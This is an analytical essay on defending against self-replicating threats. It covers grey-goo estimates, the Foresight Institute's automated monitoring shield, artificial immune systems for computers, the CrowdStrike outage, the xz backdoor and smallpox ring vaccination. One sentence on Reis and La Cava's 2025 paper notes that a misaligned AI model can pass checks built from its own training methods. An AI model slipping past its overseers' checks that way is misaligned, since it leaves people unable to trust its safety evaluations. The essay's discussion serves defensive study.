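Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, close to the doubling time in Kurzweil's example. If nothing slowed them down, one such machine and its copies could consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Distance would slow a replicator attack only if it started from a few sites. Replicators drifting on a wind of 10 metres per second would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single site, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes from a million.

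Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that the chemical work of making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. Replicators programmed to keep global warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate scientists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere. Faster ones would make the Earth hotter and be detected sooner. On these figures, they could not convert the biosphere in 90 minutes. Even if the Earth's surface reached 2,000 kelvin, hot enough to burn diamond, the last doubling would take about 1,000 seconds.

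Freitas's 20 months of warning assumes a cautious attacker who limits the heat that the replicators produce. Replicators could also kill most living things without converting them. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that they might turn a tenth of the local biomass into more replicators and store the rest in a kind of stomach. Destruction could then spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit allows. Hal, in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, considered an attacker who didn't care about limiting heat. By his reading of Freitas's equations, widely scattered replicators would take six or seven doublings to heat the Earth from a noticeable 4°C of warming to 100°C. At 100 seconds per doubling, people would have about 11 minutes of warning.

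One of Freitas's own scenarios has a similar problem. He imagined replicators that float in the air, live on carbon dioxide and sunlight, and block out the sun. Instruments could detect them at 1% of full opacity, 1.85 days after their release, but the replicators would reach full opacity about three and a half hours later. Competition for sunlight would then end their exponential growth, and he thought the defenders could catch up. His defence would use small robots to carry nets of nanometre-thick fibre down through the entire atmosphere in about 24 hours. It would need 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million sites, about one per town.

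These robots would not replicate, which partly answers Kurzweil's worry, because a warehouse of them would not look like the start of an attack that depends on replication. However, somebody would have to make 88,000 tonnes of them in advance and maintain them.

### The case for early detection

The attacks that worried Freitas most have two phases. Replicators first multiply in secret, then stop multiplying and destroy as much as they can. Defenders have several advantages in the first phase. They can stockpile large numbers of machines in advance, their machines do not have to copy themselves or hide, and disabling a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction begins, only the stockpile remains a full advantage.

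He gave a condition for keeping an outbreak from growing. If a defending robot takes *t* seconds to find and disable an attacker, and an attacker takes *τ* seconds to copy itself, the defenders' total mass must be at least *t*/*τ* times the attackers'. If *t* is 10 seconds and *τ* is 100, a tenth of the attackers' mass is enough. If the same defenders arrive ten doublings late, they need about a thousand times as much mass.

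Freitas considered having robots examine every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year to find replicators in their secret phase. He assumed 100 seconds per cell, which would require about 10²¹ robots with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres. They would use about 10 gigawatts, which he put at 0.1% of the world's power generation at the time.

Detection would be about as distributed as it could be, since the patrol would reach every leaf and every person. But Freitas wrote of "defensive authorities" and "policing authorities" and said little about who they would be. Whoever controlled 10²¹ machines with access to every human cell would have more power over people than the officials in Bostrom's Panopticon.

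McCluskey also objected that early detection may not be enough. People detected AIDS early in its spread, and they usually notice wildfires and invasions quickly, but all three have still done great damage. He saw no obvious reason to expect containment technology to improve faster than attackers' technology.

### Drexler changes his mind about runaway replicators

By 2004 Drexler regretted some of the fear his book had caused. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway replicators, or "grey goo", had hampered public debate and diverted attention from more serious issues such as strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that factories could make things with molecular precision without self-replicating machines. The tiny tools in such a factory would not work if unplugged.

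Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes an analysis by Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which explains why nobody would make grey goo by accident. A single small device would have to move through the environment, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of blueprints, digest random materials and turn them into more devices. Engineers would have to combine all these abilities deliberately, and the result would have essentially no military or commercial value. But the Center thought blackmailers or the sort of hobbyists who release computer viruses might want it.

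Drexler and Phoenix still thought nanotechnology was dangerous, but they expected other weapons to be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding. They thought the danger was best treated as a problem of military competition and arms control. In 1986 Drexler had expected the usual arms control to fail against nanotechnology. The 2004 argument leaves his reasons in place, but it makes a planet-wide shield against replicators look like a poor first priority. Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the most advanced nanotechnology was still decades away.

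Pathogens are replicators that already exist. Some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, but they can digest only certain foods and survive only in certain conditions. An epidemic spreads much more slowly than the bacteria or viruses multiply. If cases doubled every three days, one case would take 33 doublings, or 99 days, to become eight billion, even if nothing slowed the spread. A shield against pathogens would therefore have weeks to do what a shield against Kurzweil's replicators would have to do in minutes, so people, and not only machines, would have time to decide how to respond.

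### The Foresight Institute's shield

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, has tried to design an active shield that no single power controls. Peterson and colleagues sketched it in their 2017 paper, and the institute's book *Gaming the Future* develops it further. The book's design is meant to avoid two traps. In "small kills all", technology becomes so cheap that a few people can destroy civilisation. In "civilization suicide", society tries to prevent this by creating a central power, which becomes a single point of failure. Robin Hanson also stresses this second danger.

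The book also argues that even good officials of a central power are open to extortion. It adds that states that expect a world government to absorb them may attack first, so trying to create one could start a war.

A shield also has to watch small laboratories, since an attack might begin in one. Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | Who sees the information | Main weakness |
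|---|---|---|
| Surveillance from above | The authorities | It tends towards abuse |
| Surveillance in both directions | Everyone | It destroys privacy |
| Automatic monitors with agreed tripwires | Nobody, unless a monitor detects something on an agreed list | It is difficult to build |

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin expected cameras the size of mosquitoes to make surveillance unavoidable, and concluded that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. The Foresight Institute accepts that this could limit abuses. But information is most useful to those with the means to analyse it. If a city published every resident's movements, each resident could look up a few neighbours, while a large company or an intelligence agency could study everyone. Equal access could therefore still increase the power of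 those who already have the most.

The Institute prefers automatic monitors. It borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who likens them to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about the bag's owner. Cryptography might make other searches similarly limited. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting them, and existing systems use it to report only whether a picture shows a suspect's face. Zero-knowledge proofs might let the monitors' operators prove that they followed the agreed rules without revealing what they saw.

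Every machine that makes DNA could send encrypted records of its work to a screening system. The system would reveal what a laboratory was making only if the sequence matched one on an agreed list of dangerous sequences. The list would be hard to write because it would have to include dangers that people have not met yet. The Foresight Institute hopes to use the time between simulating a technology and being able to build it. During that time, many scientists could examine the simulated designs in the open, instead of leaving the job to one central organisation.

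The Institute's main precedent is Thinthread, an American surveillance programme that kept personal data encrypted until a judge agreed to unlock them. According to the Institute, the US National Security Agency (NSA) instead kept unencrypted data and only limited what each analyst could look up, while the court meant to supervise it approved almost every request. If judges had approved Thinthread requests as readily, their permission would have been a weak safeguard there too. The Institute also draws a more troubling lesson, that an agency able to build a monitoring system with privacy safeguards can also build one without them, as the NSA chose to do.

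### Guards that watch one another

*Gaming the Future* therefore proposes monitors and enforcers that watch one another as well as the public. Several parties would each run part of the shield, and if one part started attacking people or helping someone break the rules, the others would shut it down together. The Institute calls this a mutually suspicious system and compares it to a blockchain such as Ethereum, where many computers check the same records so that no participant has to be trusted.

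Having the parts of an active shield watch each other works better against violence than against spying, because the other parts can see when one uses force. If one secretly passes on what it has learned about a laboratory, outsiders may not notice, because the system is supposed to hide that information from everyone. The Institute admits that this is a hard problem, since the monitors have to keep other people's secrets and also prove to outsiders that they are doing so.

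The shared design is another weakness because it allows common-cause failure. The Institute wants the rules and software to be open to inspection by everyone, and all parties to deploy them at the same time. An attacker who found a flaw in the shared software could take over the whole shield, however many parties there were. Open inspection makes such flaws rarer, but the parties would need to write different software for the same rules to reduce the damage from those that remain.

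The shield also needs a way to act on what it detects, which the Institute expects to involve robots. As an early step, it suggests that every automated system able to kill people, including today's military drones, should carry the equivalent of a police body camera. Governments might at first wait 20 years to publish the recordings, and later agree to a shorter delay. The Institute also notes that the United States once offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorised launches, because any false launch endangers everyone.

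False alarms are much more serious when robots act without waiting for people. Suppose the world had ten million machines for making DNA, each did ten jobs a day, and the monitors wrongly flagged one job in a million. The shield would act against 100 innocent laboratories every day. Officials could easily check 100 cases a day if the danger were an epidemic that took weeks to spread, but they would not have time if the shield had to stop Kurzweil's replicators.

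### What the proposal's authors admit

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the Foresight proposal, including the risk that trying to build a shield might cause a war. Ideally all the major powers would deploy it together, but once they have a finished design, any of them could deploy it alone and use it to dominate the others. Each may therefore want to go first out of fear, even if none of them wants a conflict. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and see no simple answer to it.

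Even if two governments both prefer a joint shield, a small amount of distrust would be enough to make each of them deploy first. Suppose a government values joint deployment at 10, deploying first at 6, and finding that its rival has deployed first at −100. If it waits, and believes with probability *p* that its rival will wait too, it can expect 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is more than 6 only if *p* is above about 96%, so a 4% doubt about its rival is enough to make it go first. The Baruch Plan failed partly because of a similar fear. Opening a shield to inspection does not remove this fear, because inspectors can learn what the system would do but not when a rival will switch it on.

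Automatic rules also depend on electronic evidence from sensors, and somebody who controls a sensor can feed it false evidence. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, and the Foresight Institute says that it becomes pressing only after people have solved all the other problems. That seems to understate the difficulty, because a laboratory could defeat perfect encryption and rules by putting its sensor in front of the wrong machine. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, which is why they use seals, take their own samples and visit in person.

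The Institute's most serious admission is its "great fear" that an active shield is a "permanent military takeover". It also says that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power in any transition to a more balanced world, and that either could deploy a version without safeguards. It still favours trying to build a shield with internal controls because it expects that society will otherwise end up with automatic surveillance and enforcement that have none.

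That argument depends on automatic enforcement being inevitable. If governments could agree not to build it, or if it proved much harder than expected, the shield would create the danger it is supposed to control. The evidence for inevitability is mixed. Surveillance has become much cheaper, and several armies use drones that need little human control. But a worldwide system able to overpower any state is a far larger undertaking, and nobody has come close to building one.

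### How decentralised is a monopoly of force?

Peterson and colleagues present their shield as a decentralised defence, but they say it would create and maintain "an effective monopoly of force". It would enforce rules of voluntary interaction and take immediate physical action against any part that malfunctioned.

The shield would be decentralised in some respects. Detection and action would be spread over many machines with many owners, and no owner could turn the shield against the public without the others noticing. But everyone would live under one set of rules, and nobody could opt out. A country that considered the rules too strict or too weak could not replace them with its own without becoming a target.

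Much therefore depends on who can change the rules. Suppose 100 parties run the shield. If any 60 can change the rules, they can impose their wishes on the other 40, who have no army to resist with. If all 100 must agree, no majority can abuse the shield, but a single party can block the correction of a mistake. Peterson and colleagues begin their paper with James Madison's remark that a government must be able to control the governed and also be obliged to control itself. The quotation fits because they describe something close to a constitution for a world government, with machines in place of police.

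This plan would still be better than a world government under one ruler. Divided powers have protected people in many countries, though imperfectly, and the Foresight Institute would support them with defence pacts, trade and agreements among scientists. But the plan shares several risks with Bostrom's preventive policing, including worldwide reach, dependence on common technology and the possibility that bad rules last for ever.

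Peterson and colleagues also say that defending against an attack is much more achievable than preventing one, which suggests a more modest kind of shield. Sensors in a building's ventilation could detect an unfamiliar pathogen, start the filters and warn the people inside. The owner could install them without anyone's permission, neighbouring buildings could use different designs, and no part of the system would need to overpower anybody. Such a shield would be useless against replicators that destroy the biosphere in 90 minutes, but it might provide much of the protection needed against a virus that takes weeks to spread, without requiring a monopoly of force.

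## Immune systems for computers

Programmers have built artificial immune systems for computers and measured how well they work, whereas nobody has built a planet-wide active shield. Some of these systems gave each machine its own random detectors, much as each body makes its own random set of T cells. IBM's system was also inspired by the immune system, but it used a central laboratory. Because attackers test computer defences every day, these systems provide better evidence about the immune analogy than thought experiments about replicators do.

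### Random detectors in software

In the early 1990s, most antivirus programs searched for signatures, patterns of code from viruses already analysed, so they could miss a new virus. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, tried to detect any change to a file, whatever the cause. They copied negative selection, the process by which the thymus removes T cells that react to the body's own proteins. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

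The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cut the protected data into strings of equal length. These strings are the "self".
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches a self string. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions.
4. Keep the remaining strings as detectors and regularly compare them with the protected data. If a detector matches, the data have changed.

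Suppose a tiny file consists of the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The random string 1000 is rejected as a detector because its last three digits agree with those of 0000. The string 1101 agrees with none of the four in two adjacent positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0101, its last three digits agree with the detector's, and the program raises an alarm.

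The number of detectors needed depends on *P*ₘ, the probability that two random strings match. For strings of *l* symbols from an alphabet of *m* symbols, it is roughly *m*⁻ʳ[(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1]. A single detector misses a random change with probability 1 − *P*ₘ, so *N* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *P*ₘ)ᴺ, or about e^(−*P*ₘ*N*). To keep the chance of a miss down to *P*_f, the program therefore needs

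*N* = −ln(*P*_f) / *P*ₘ.

With strings of 32 binary digits and *r* = 8, *P*ₘ is about 0.05. Missing no more than 10% of changes takes 2.303 / 0.0502, or 46 detectors. The formula does not include file size, so 46 detectors should be enough for a large file as well as a small one.

Finding those 46 takes the most computation. A random string matches none of the *S* self strings with probability (1 − *P*ₘ)ˢ, so the program has to try about *N*/(1 − *P*ₘ)ˢ candidates to find *N* that pass.

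| Self strings protected | Detectors | Random candidates tried |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46 | 69 |
| 64 | 46 | 1,253 |
| 128 | 46 | 34,915 |
| 256 | 46 | about 24 million (from the formula) |

The first three rows are averages over 1,000 trials. With 128 strings, the detectors caught 84.3% of random changes, below the predicted 90.6%. Forrest and colleagues point out that a looser or stricter matching rule can reduce the computation required, which is lowest when *P*ₘ is about one divided by the number of self strings.

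The researchers also tested a real virus called Timid, which rewrites the first five bytes of a program and adds 300 bytes at the end. Ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. Small changes were harder to detect. When the researchers altered a single character in another program, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time and 100 caught it 76%. The method cannot detect deletions, and it works only for data that change little.

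Its main attraction was that each computer could make its own random detectors. If five computers each missed 10% of viruses independently, together they would do as well as the city's five defences. A random number generator would make their detectors differ, whereas someone would have to persuade five hospitals to buy different tests.

### Holes that every machine shares

However, the misses are not fully independent. In the four-string example, 1101 is the only valid detector among the 16 possible strings. It catches eight of the 12 abnormal strings and misses 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010. Any detector that matched one of these four would also match part of the normal file, so the program would discard it. Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, call such strings holes. A thousand computers protecting the same file with the same matching rule would all have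 the same four holes, however many random strings they tried, which is a common-cause failure.

To fix this, they had each computer rearrange the digits in its own way before comparing strings. If a second machine swaps the two middle digits of everything it reads, its only valid detector is 1010, which catches two of the first machine's four holes, 0110 and 1000. Hofmeyr and Forrest compare this to MHC molecules, which differ between people and so present different fragments of the same virus.

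In realistic data, neighbouring digits often belong together, and Stibor, Timmis and Eckert found that random rearrangements break up the regions of normal data. The detectors are then scattered across the space of possible strings instead of surrounding those regions, and holes appear where no normal data should be.

### A detector for a network

Hofmeyr and Forrest applied the idea to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. Their system, LISYS, describes each connection with 49 binary digits that encode the addresses of the two computers and the service they use. Each computer has 100 detectors.

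A new detector starts as a random string. If it matches any connection in its first four days, the system replaces it. Detectors that pass this test last two weeks on average, and each raises an alarm only after about ten matches close together. A human operator then has a day to confirm that the connection is hostile. If the operator does, the detector can become a memory detector, which needs only one match to raise an alarm; otherwise, the system deletes it.

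Hofmeyr and Forrest's system has no equivalent of the thymus. They had each machine test its own detectors because they thought a central testing place would be a single point of failure.

They recorded 50 days of normal traffic and the logs of seven real incidents, most of which were attempts to find weak points. In simulations based on these data, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised 1.76 false alarms a day. Security specialists at the time considered fewer than ten a day very low. Several features borrowed from immunity contributed to this result. Shortening the probation period to half a day raised false alarms to about 15 a day, and requiring confirmation cut false alarms by a factor of three. In a separate test with 1,000 unfamiliar connections, LISYS detected 25% the first time and 75% when they were repeated 20 days later.

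These are good results for a very simple system, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers removed traffic to web and file servers, because such servers constantly exchange data with unfamiliar computers and have no stable pattern of normal connections. The system would therefore have missed an attack through a web server. A patient attacker could also stay below the ten-match threshold.

LISYS also depends on a person to confirm its alarms. If a real intrusion happened once a month, the operator would see about 53 false alarms for each true one. The false alarms require no work, since a detector dies if the operator doesn't confirm its alarm. But an operator who habitually ignored alarms would also kill detectors that had found real attacks.

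### Why the method did not take over

LISYS does not examine what happens inside a connection, so it cannot detect an intruder who misuses an ordinary one. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tried to fix this by recording 33 features of each connection, such as its duration and the number of packets. Generating 1,000 detectors took about 20 hours. These caught fewer than 16% of the intrusion records and wrongly flagged 12.63% of the normal ones, so an alarm was weak evidence of an intrusion.

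The researchers calculated that they would need about 644 million detectors to catch 80% of intrusions in a small part of 20 minutes of network traffic. Their PC needed more than a minute to make each detector, so the full set would take 1,429 years. A human body could handle that number without difficulty because it makes and tests its T cells in parallel.

Balthrop and his colleagues replied that Kim and Bentley had chosen a poor matching threshold and an unsuitable encoding. Kim and Bentley answered that a lower threshold had produced no valid detectors in a day. In a later review, *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), Kim, Bentley and colleagues conceded that the fault could lie in the matching rule and the way they represented the data rather than in negative selection itself. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman retested a simplified LISYS on more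 controlled data to see which settings mattered most for false alarms. A related test that Kim and colleagues describe used only six computers, so it doesn't settle whether the method works on a large network.

Other attempts also ran into problems of scale. According to the same review, a US Air Force team's immune-inspired virus scanner caught up to 89% of test infections but would have needed about a year to scan an 8-gigabyte disk. The review also reports that Stibor and his colleagues studied an improved version of the matching rule and found that detectors with a short matching length are too crude to separate normal from abnormal data, but the time needed to generate detectors grows exponentially with the matching length.

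Negative selection was appealing because it needs no examples of attacks. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a version that uses real numbers instead of binary strings and found that it needed both normal and abnormal examples to be accurate. The one-class support vector machine, an established statistical method, needed only normal examples.

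Kim and Bentley concluded that programmers had relied on negative selection to do too much. In the body, it only filters out harmful cells, while clonal selection multiplies the useful ones. They recommended dividing the work the same way in software. Schrom and colleagues, including Forrest, still regard the early systems as successes but admit that those systems are "decades old".

### IBM's central laboratory

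IBM's researchers copied the immune system's functions but not its methods. In an early design by Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues, described in Kim and colleagues' review, a computer that suspected a virus lured it into infecting decoy programs. A changed decoy almost certainly meant a virus. The computer then extracted the virus's signature, cleaned the infected files and sent the signature to neighbouring machines. The design was largely decentralised. Kephart's team gave no details of its performance.

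The commercial "digital immune system", which IBM developed with the antivirus company Symantec in the late 1990s, moved the analysis to a central laboratory. Software on a customer's machine detected a suspicious file and sent a copy to an administrator's computer, which forwarded it to the laboratory. If the laboratory already had a cure for the virus, it sent that to the customer. Otherwise, automated equipment let the virus infect decoys on isolated machines, extracted a signature, wrote a repair procedure and tested both. The laboratory sent the new cure to the infected machine first and then to other customers.

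Detection and repair were therefore local, while one laboratory decided what counted as a virus and how to remove it. This division makes sense because software is easy to copy. Each human body has to make its own antibodies, even after a vaccine, but a computer can install a cure that another computer made, so one good analysis can protect every customer. In Hirshleifer's terms, finding a cure is a best-shot good, and a thousand machines that each analysed the same virus would mostly waste their effort.

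Centralisation also created risks. During a large outbreak, thousands of machines might send samples at once. IBM's designers dealt with this by having intermediate computers handle queries about known viruses and filter out duplicate samples. A bad cure was harder to protect against, because the network would deliver it to everybody as quickly as a good one.

Most modern antivirus products resemble IBM's system more than Forrest's. They have sensors on customers' machines and some local software that blocks suspicious behaviour, but also rely on the manufacturer's laboratories and frequent updates. Several companies compete, so antivirus protection as a whole is a collection of centralised defences. One laboratory may catch a virus that another misses, though few customers run more than one product.

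### Has the technological immune system kept pace?

In a discussion published as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that software viruses had become more sophisticated but had not shut down computer networks, because technological immune systems had "kept pace with the dangers". He expected an even better defence against engineered pathogens, since people would work much harder to stop something that could kill them. Kurzweil (2006) admits that software viruses cause billions of dollars of damage, but claims that nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds. He credits a self-regulating system that responds to new threats within hours or days, without certifying programmers or products.

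The internet has survived viruses, and its benefits have far exceeded the damage from them, but a response that takes hours can be too slow. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines, flights and much of South Korea's internet service. Microsoft had provided the centralised part of the defence by publishing a patch six months earlier, but the defence failed because thousands of separate owners had not installed it.

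Slammer did little except copy itself. If it had also erased disks, no laboratory could have responded in time. Kurzweil's evidence therefore depends partly on what attackers wanted. Schrom and colleagues point out that spyware resembles a herpesvirus more than Ebola, because it can't collect data from a computer that no longer works. Most criminals also need a working internet to steal. Somebody who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have no such reason to hold back.

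Computers are also much easier to repair than people. An owner with a good backup can erase an infected machine and start again. Kurzweil may be right that society would put far more effort into stopping a lethal pathogen, but that effort could not bring back people who had already died.

His explanation gives too much credit to the lack of regulation. Free entry lets new companies try new defences, but the quick responses he praises came largely from companies that control their own updates, so their success is weak evidence about whether a defence without central institutions would work.

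### The danger of one operating system

In September 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and they argued that this monoculture was a security risk to society. One flaw could let an attack spread to nearly every machine, and each infected machine would help to attack the rest. They added that Microsoft had tied its products tightly together, which made the software more complicated and harder for customers to leave. Among other measures, they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry.

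Schrom and colleagues note that users of rare operating systems gain some protection because attackers prefer the largest group of targets. But part of this protection comes from the systems being rare, so it would shrink if everyone moved to the same alternative.

Whether mixing operating systems helps depends on what the owner fears. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance per year of a flaw that lets an attacker take over every machine that runs it. A hospital with one system has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two systems, that chance falls to 1%, and the hospital is much more likely to keep treating patients. The second system acts like an extra defender in this case. But the chance of losing at least half the computers rises to 19%. If every machine can open the patient records, an attacker can steal them by breaking into either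 system, so the second system nearly doubles the risk of theft, much as an extra holder of a dangerous virus adds to the risk of its release.

The calculation assumes that flaws are independent, which may not be true even of separately written software. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their flaws were independent. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For AI, Reis and La Cava's 2025 paper similarly recommends that developers detect misaligned behaviour with methods unlike those they used in training, because a process that relies on one kind of method may be "doomed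 to success", passing its own checks whether or not the model is safe.

Diversity still helped Ethereum in December 2025. The computers that validate its blockchain run several independently written programs, and soon after an upgrade, a bug in one of them, Prysm, cut participation in the network's votes to about 75%. Ethereum needs two-thirds to make its records final, so it could still do so while the Prysm team dealt with the problem. If more than a third of validators had used Prysm, the network would have kept adding records but could not have made them final. Geer's limit of one half would therefore be too high for Ethereum, and the safe share for one supplier depends on how much of a system has to keep working.

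Operating systems also produce some variety without users having to choose or learn anything. Address-space randomisation, an example from Schrom and colleagues, puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory. An attack that relies on a fixed location will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. The company that supplies the operating system makes its customers' machines differ, much as one genome makes every T cell shuffle its receptor genes. But randomisation doesn't protect against flaws in the program's logic, such as accepting the wrong password.

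### The CrowdStrike outage

Businesses around the world use Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, to detect intruders. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent computers running Falcon a file that described new kinds of suspicious behaviour. The file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when only 20 had been supplied. CrowdStrike's automated checks had missed the error, and because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

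CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Many computers could not stay running long enough to download the fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

The outage resembles an autoimmune disease, since a defence disabled what it was meant to protect. It also shows that a product with a small market share can be a dangerous single point of failure. The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of those running Windows, but many belonged to organisations that millions of people relied on. Computers running macOS and Linux kept working, as Geer's argument implies they would.

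Customers had little power to limit the damage, because they could delay new versions of the Falcon program but not the frequent files about new threats. CrowdStrike now sends those files out in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could then have stopped the release.

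Delaying an update also gives attacks more time to spread. If an attack doubled every ten minutes, it would grow 64-fold in an hour. The outage is a good argument for testing updates on a few machines first, but it does not show that customers would be safer without central updates. Showing that would require knowing how many attacks those updates had stopped, and the news seldom covers prevented attacks.

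Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. It distributed a bot-detection data file that was too large for its software to handle, and many major websites were unavailable for hours.

### The xz backdoor

A few months before the CrowdStrike outage, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who helped to develop the database PostgreSQL, stopped an attack that might have been much more dangerous. While running performance tests in March 2024, he noticed that remote logins to his Linux machine took about half a second longer than usual. He had also seen some odd error messages. He traced both problems to xz Utils, a free set of data-compression tools included in almost every version of Linux.

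Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project. Its only regular maintainer, Lasse Collin, was overworked, and other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept help. After gaining the ability to publish new versions, Jia Tan released two with a backdoor that let anyone with a secret key run commands on certain machines without logging in. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data in the project's public files, but the script that activated it appeared only in the packages people downloaded.

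No central authority had detected the backdoor. Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate, because xz is open-source software, whose code anyone can read. But he was not inspecting it for security, and he might have missed a more efficient backdoor. Nobody can tell from this one success how many similar backdoors remain undetected. AI tools that find flaws could make such discoveries less dependent on luck.

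The attack also exploited weaknesses of a decentralised system. Thousands of organisations relied on the same compression library, maintained by one tired volunteer. This made them a monoculture, even though no company had imposed it. Any of them could have paid for a careful review, but each could leave that to somebody else.

Variety and delay limited the damage. The backdoor worked only on the versions of Linux that indirectly connected the login program to xz. Most of the main Linux distributors also try new software in test versions before they include it in the stable versions that businesses use. Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after its first release, when it had reached several test versions but almost none of the stable ones. A system that installed every update immediately would have spread the backdoor much further.

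The response was more centralised than the discovery. Freund told the distributors' security teams privately before he published his findings on 29 March. They withdrew the affected versions, and the US government's cybersecurity agency told users to return to an earlier one. Few users could have judged which version was safe. But the distributors could not remove every copy. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in dozens of software packages on Docker Hub, a public site from which programmers download ready-made systems.

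## Pandemic defence

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in an hour, but vaccinators have to reach people one at a time. Fighting an epidemic therefore takes many local workers, even when a central body designs and supplies the defences. The smallpox programme combined central and local work unusually well. During Covid-19, both central and local institutions had great successes and serious failures.

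### How smallpox ended

Smallpox killed nearly a third of the people who caught its more severe form. In *Smallpox*, Small (2011) estimates that the disease killed more than half a billion people in the twentieth century, though other estimates are closer to 300 million. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified eradication programme, smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year in more than 30 countries. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

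Donald Henderson ran the programme from a central office in Geneva with a staff of about ten, who set standards for the vaccine, arranged for laboratories to test it and distributed donated doses, most of them from the Soviet Union. *Smallpox Eradication* describes how manufacturers supplied the vaccine as a freeze-dried powder that survived heat. A new two-pronged needle used much less vaccine, and almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes. National programmes hired the vaccinators. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, Henderson considered one of WHO's regional offices "unable to function as a good post office". He sent supplies directly to the countries that asked for them and let the paperwork follow.

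The smallpox vaccination campaign first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. If each case infects *R* people in a population without immunity, it infects *R*(1 − *v*) people when a fraction *v* is immune. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, so *v* must exceed 1 − 1/*R*. With an *R* of 5, a plausible figure for smallpox, the threshold is 80%.

The formula assumes that unvaccinated people are spread evenly through the population, but they were often clustered. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, where a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of 23 million people. The region still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. WHO's experts responded by asking countries to vaccinate everybody, which critics dismissed as impossible. Some teams raised their totals by repeatedly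 vaccinating the same schoolchildren, who were easy to find.

### Vaccinating around each case

The alternative arose in December 1966, when William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries to report cases by radio, and his team vaccinated the people around each case. Transmission stopped even though fewer than half of the region's people had received the vaccine. The idea had precedents, including in the English town of Leicester, which had relied on prompt notification, isolation and quarantine from 1877 (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, 2024, *Etymologia*). Henderson adopted Foege's method and promoted it worldwide.

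The article *Smallpox* describes how it worked:

1. Searchers went from village to village and followed up rumours of cases.
2. They isolated each patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs fell off.
3. They traced and vaccinated the patient's contacts, then the neighbours and everyone in villages within 5 km, using hand-drawn maps and lists of residents.
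4. They telephoned or telegraphed the health authorities wherever the patient had probably caught the disease or had since travelled, so that searches could start there too.

This "ring vaccination" directed vaccine to the places where the virus was. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* simulates a town of 10,000 people with ten initial cases. When 200 people a day were vaccinated regardless of where the cases were, an average of 47.7 people died. Adding 20 vaccinations a day around known cases reduced the average to 20.1.

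Smallpox suited ring vaccination because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, most patients became infectious only after they felt ill, and the vaccine could work even a few days after exposure. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which the method can succeed if doctors diagnose infectious cases rapidly, although the time needed varies greatly. A virus that spreads before its victims feel ill would be much harder to contain this way.

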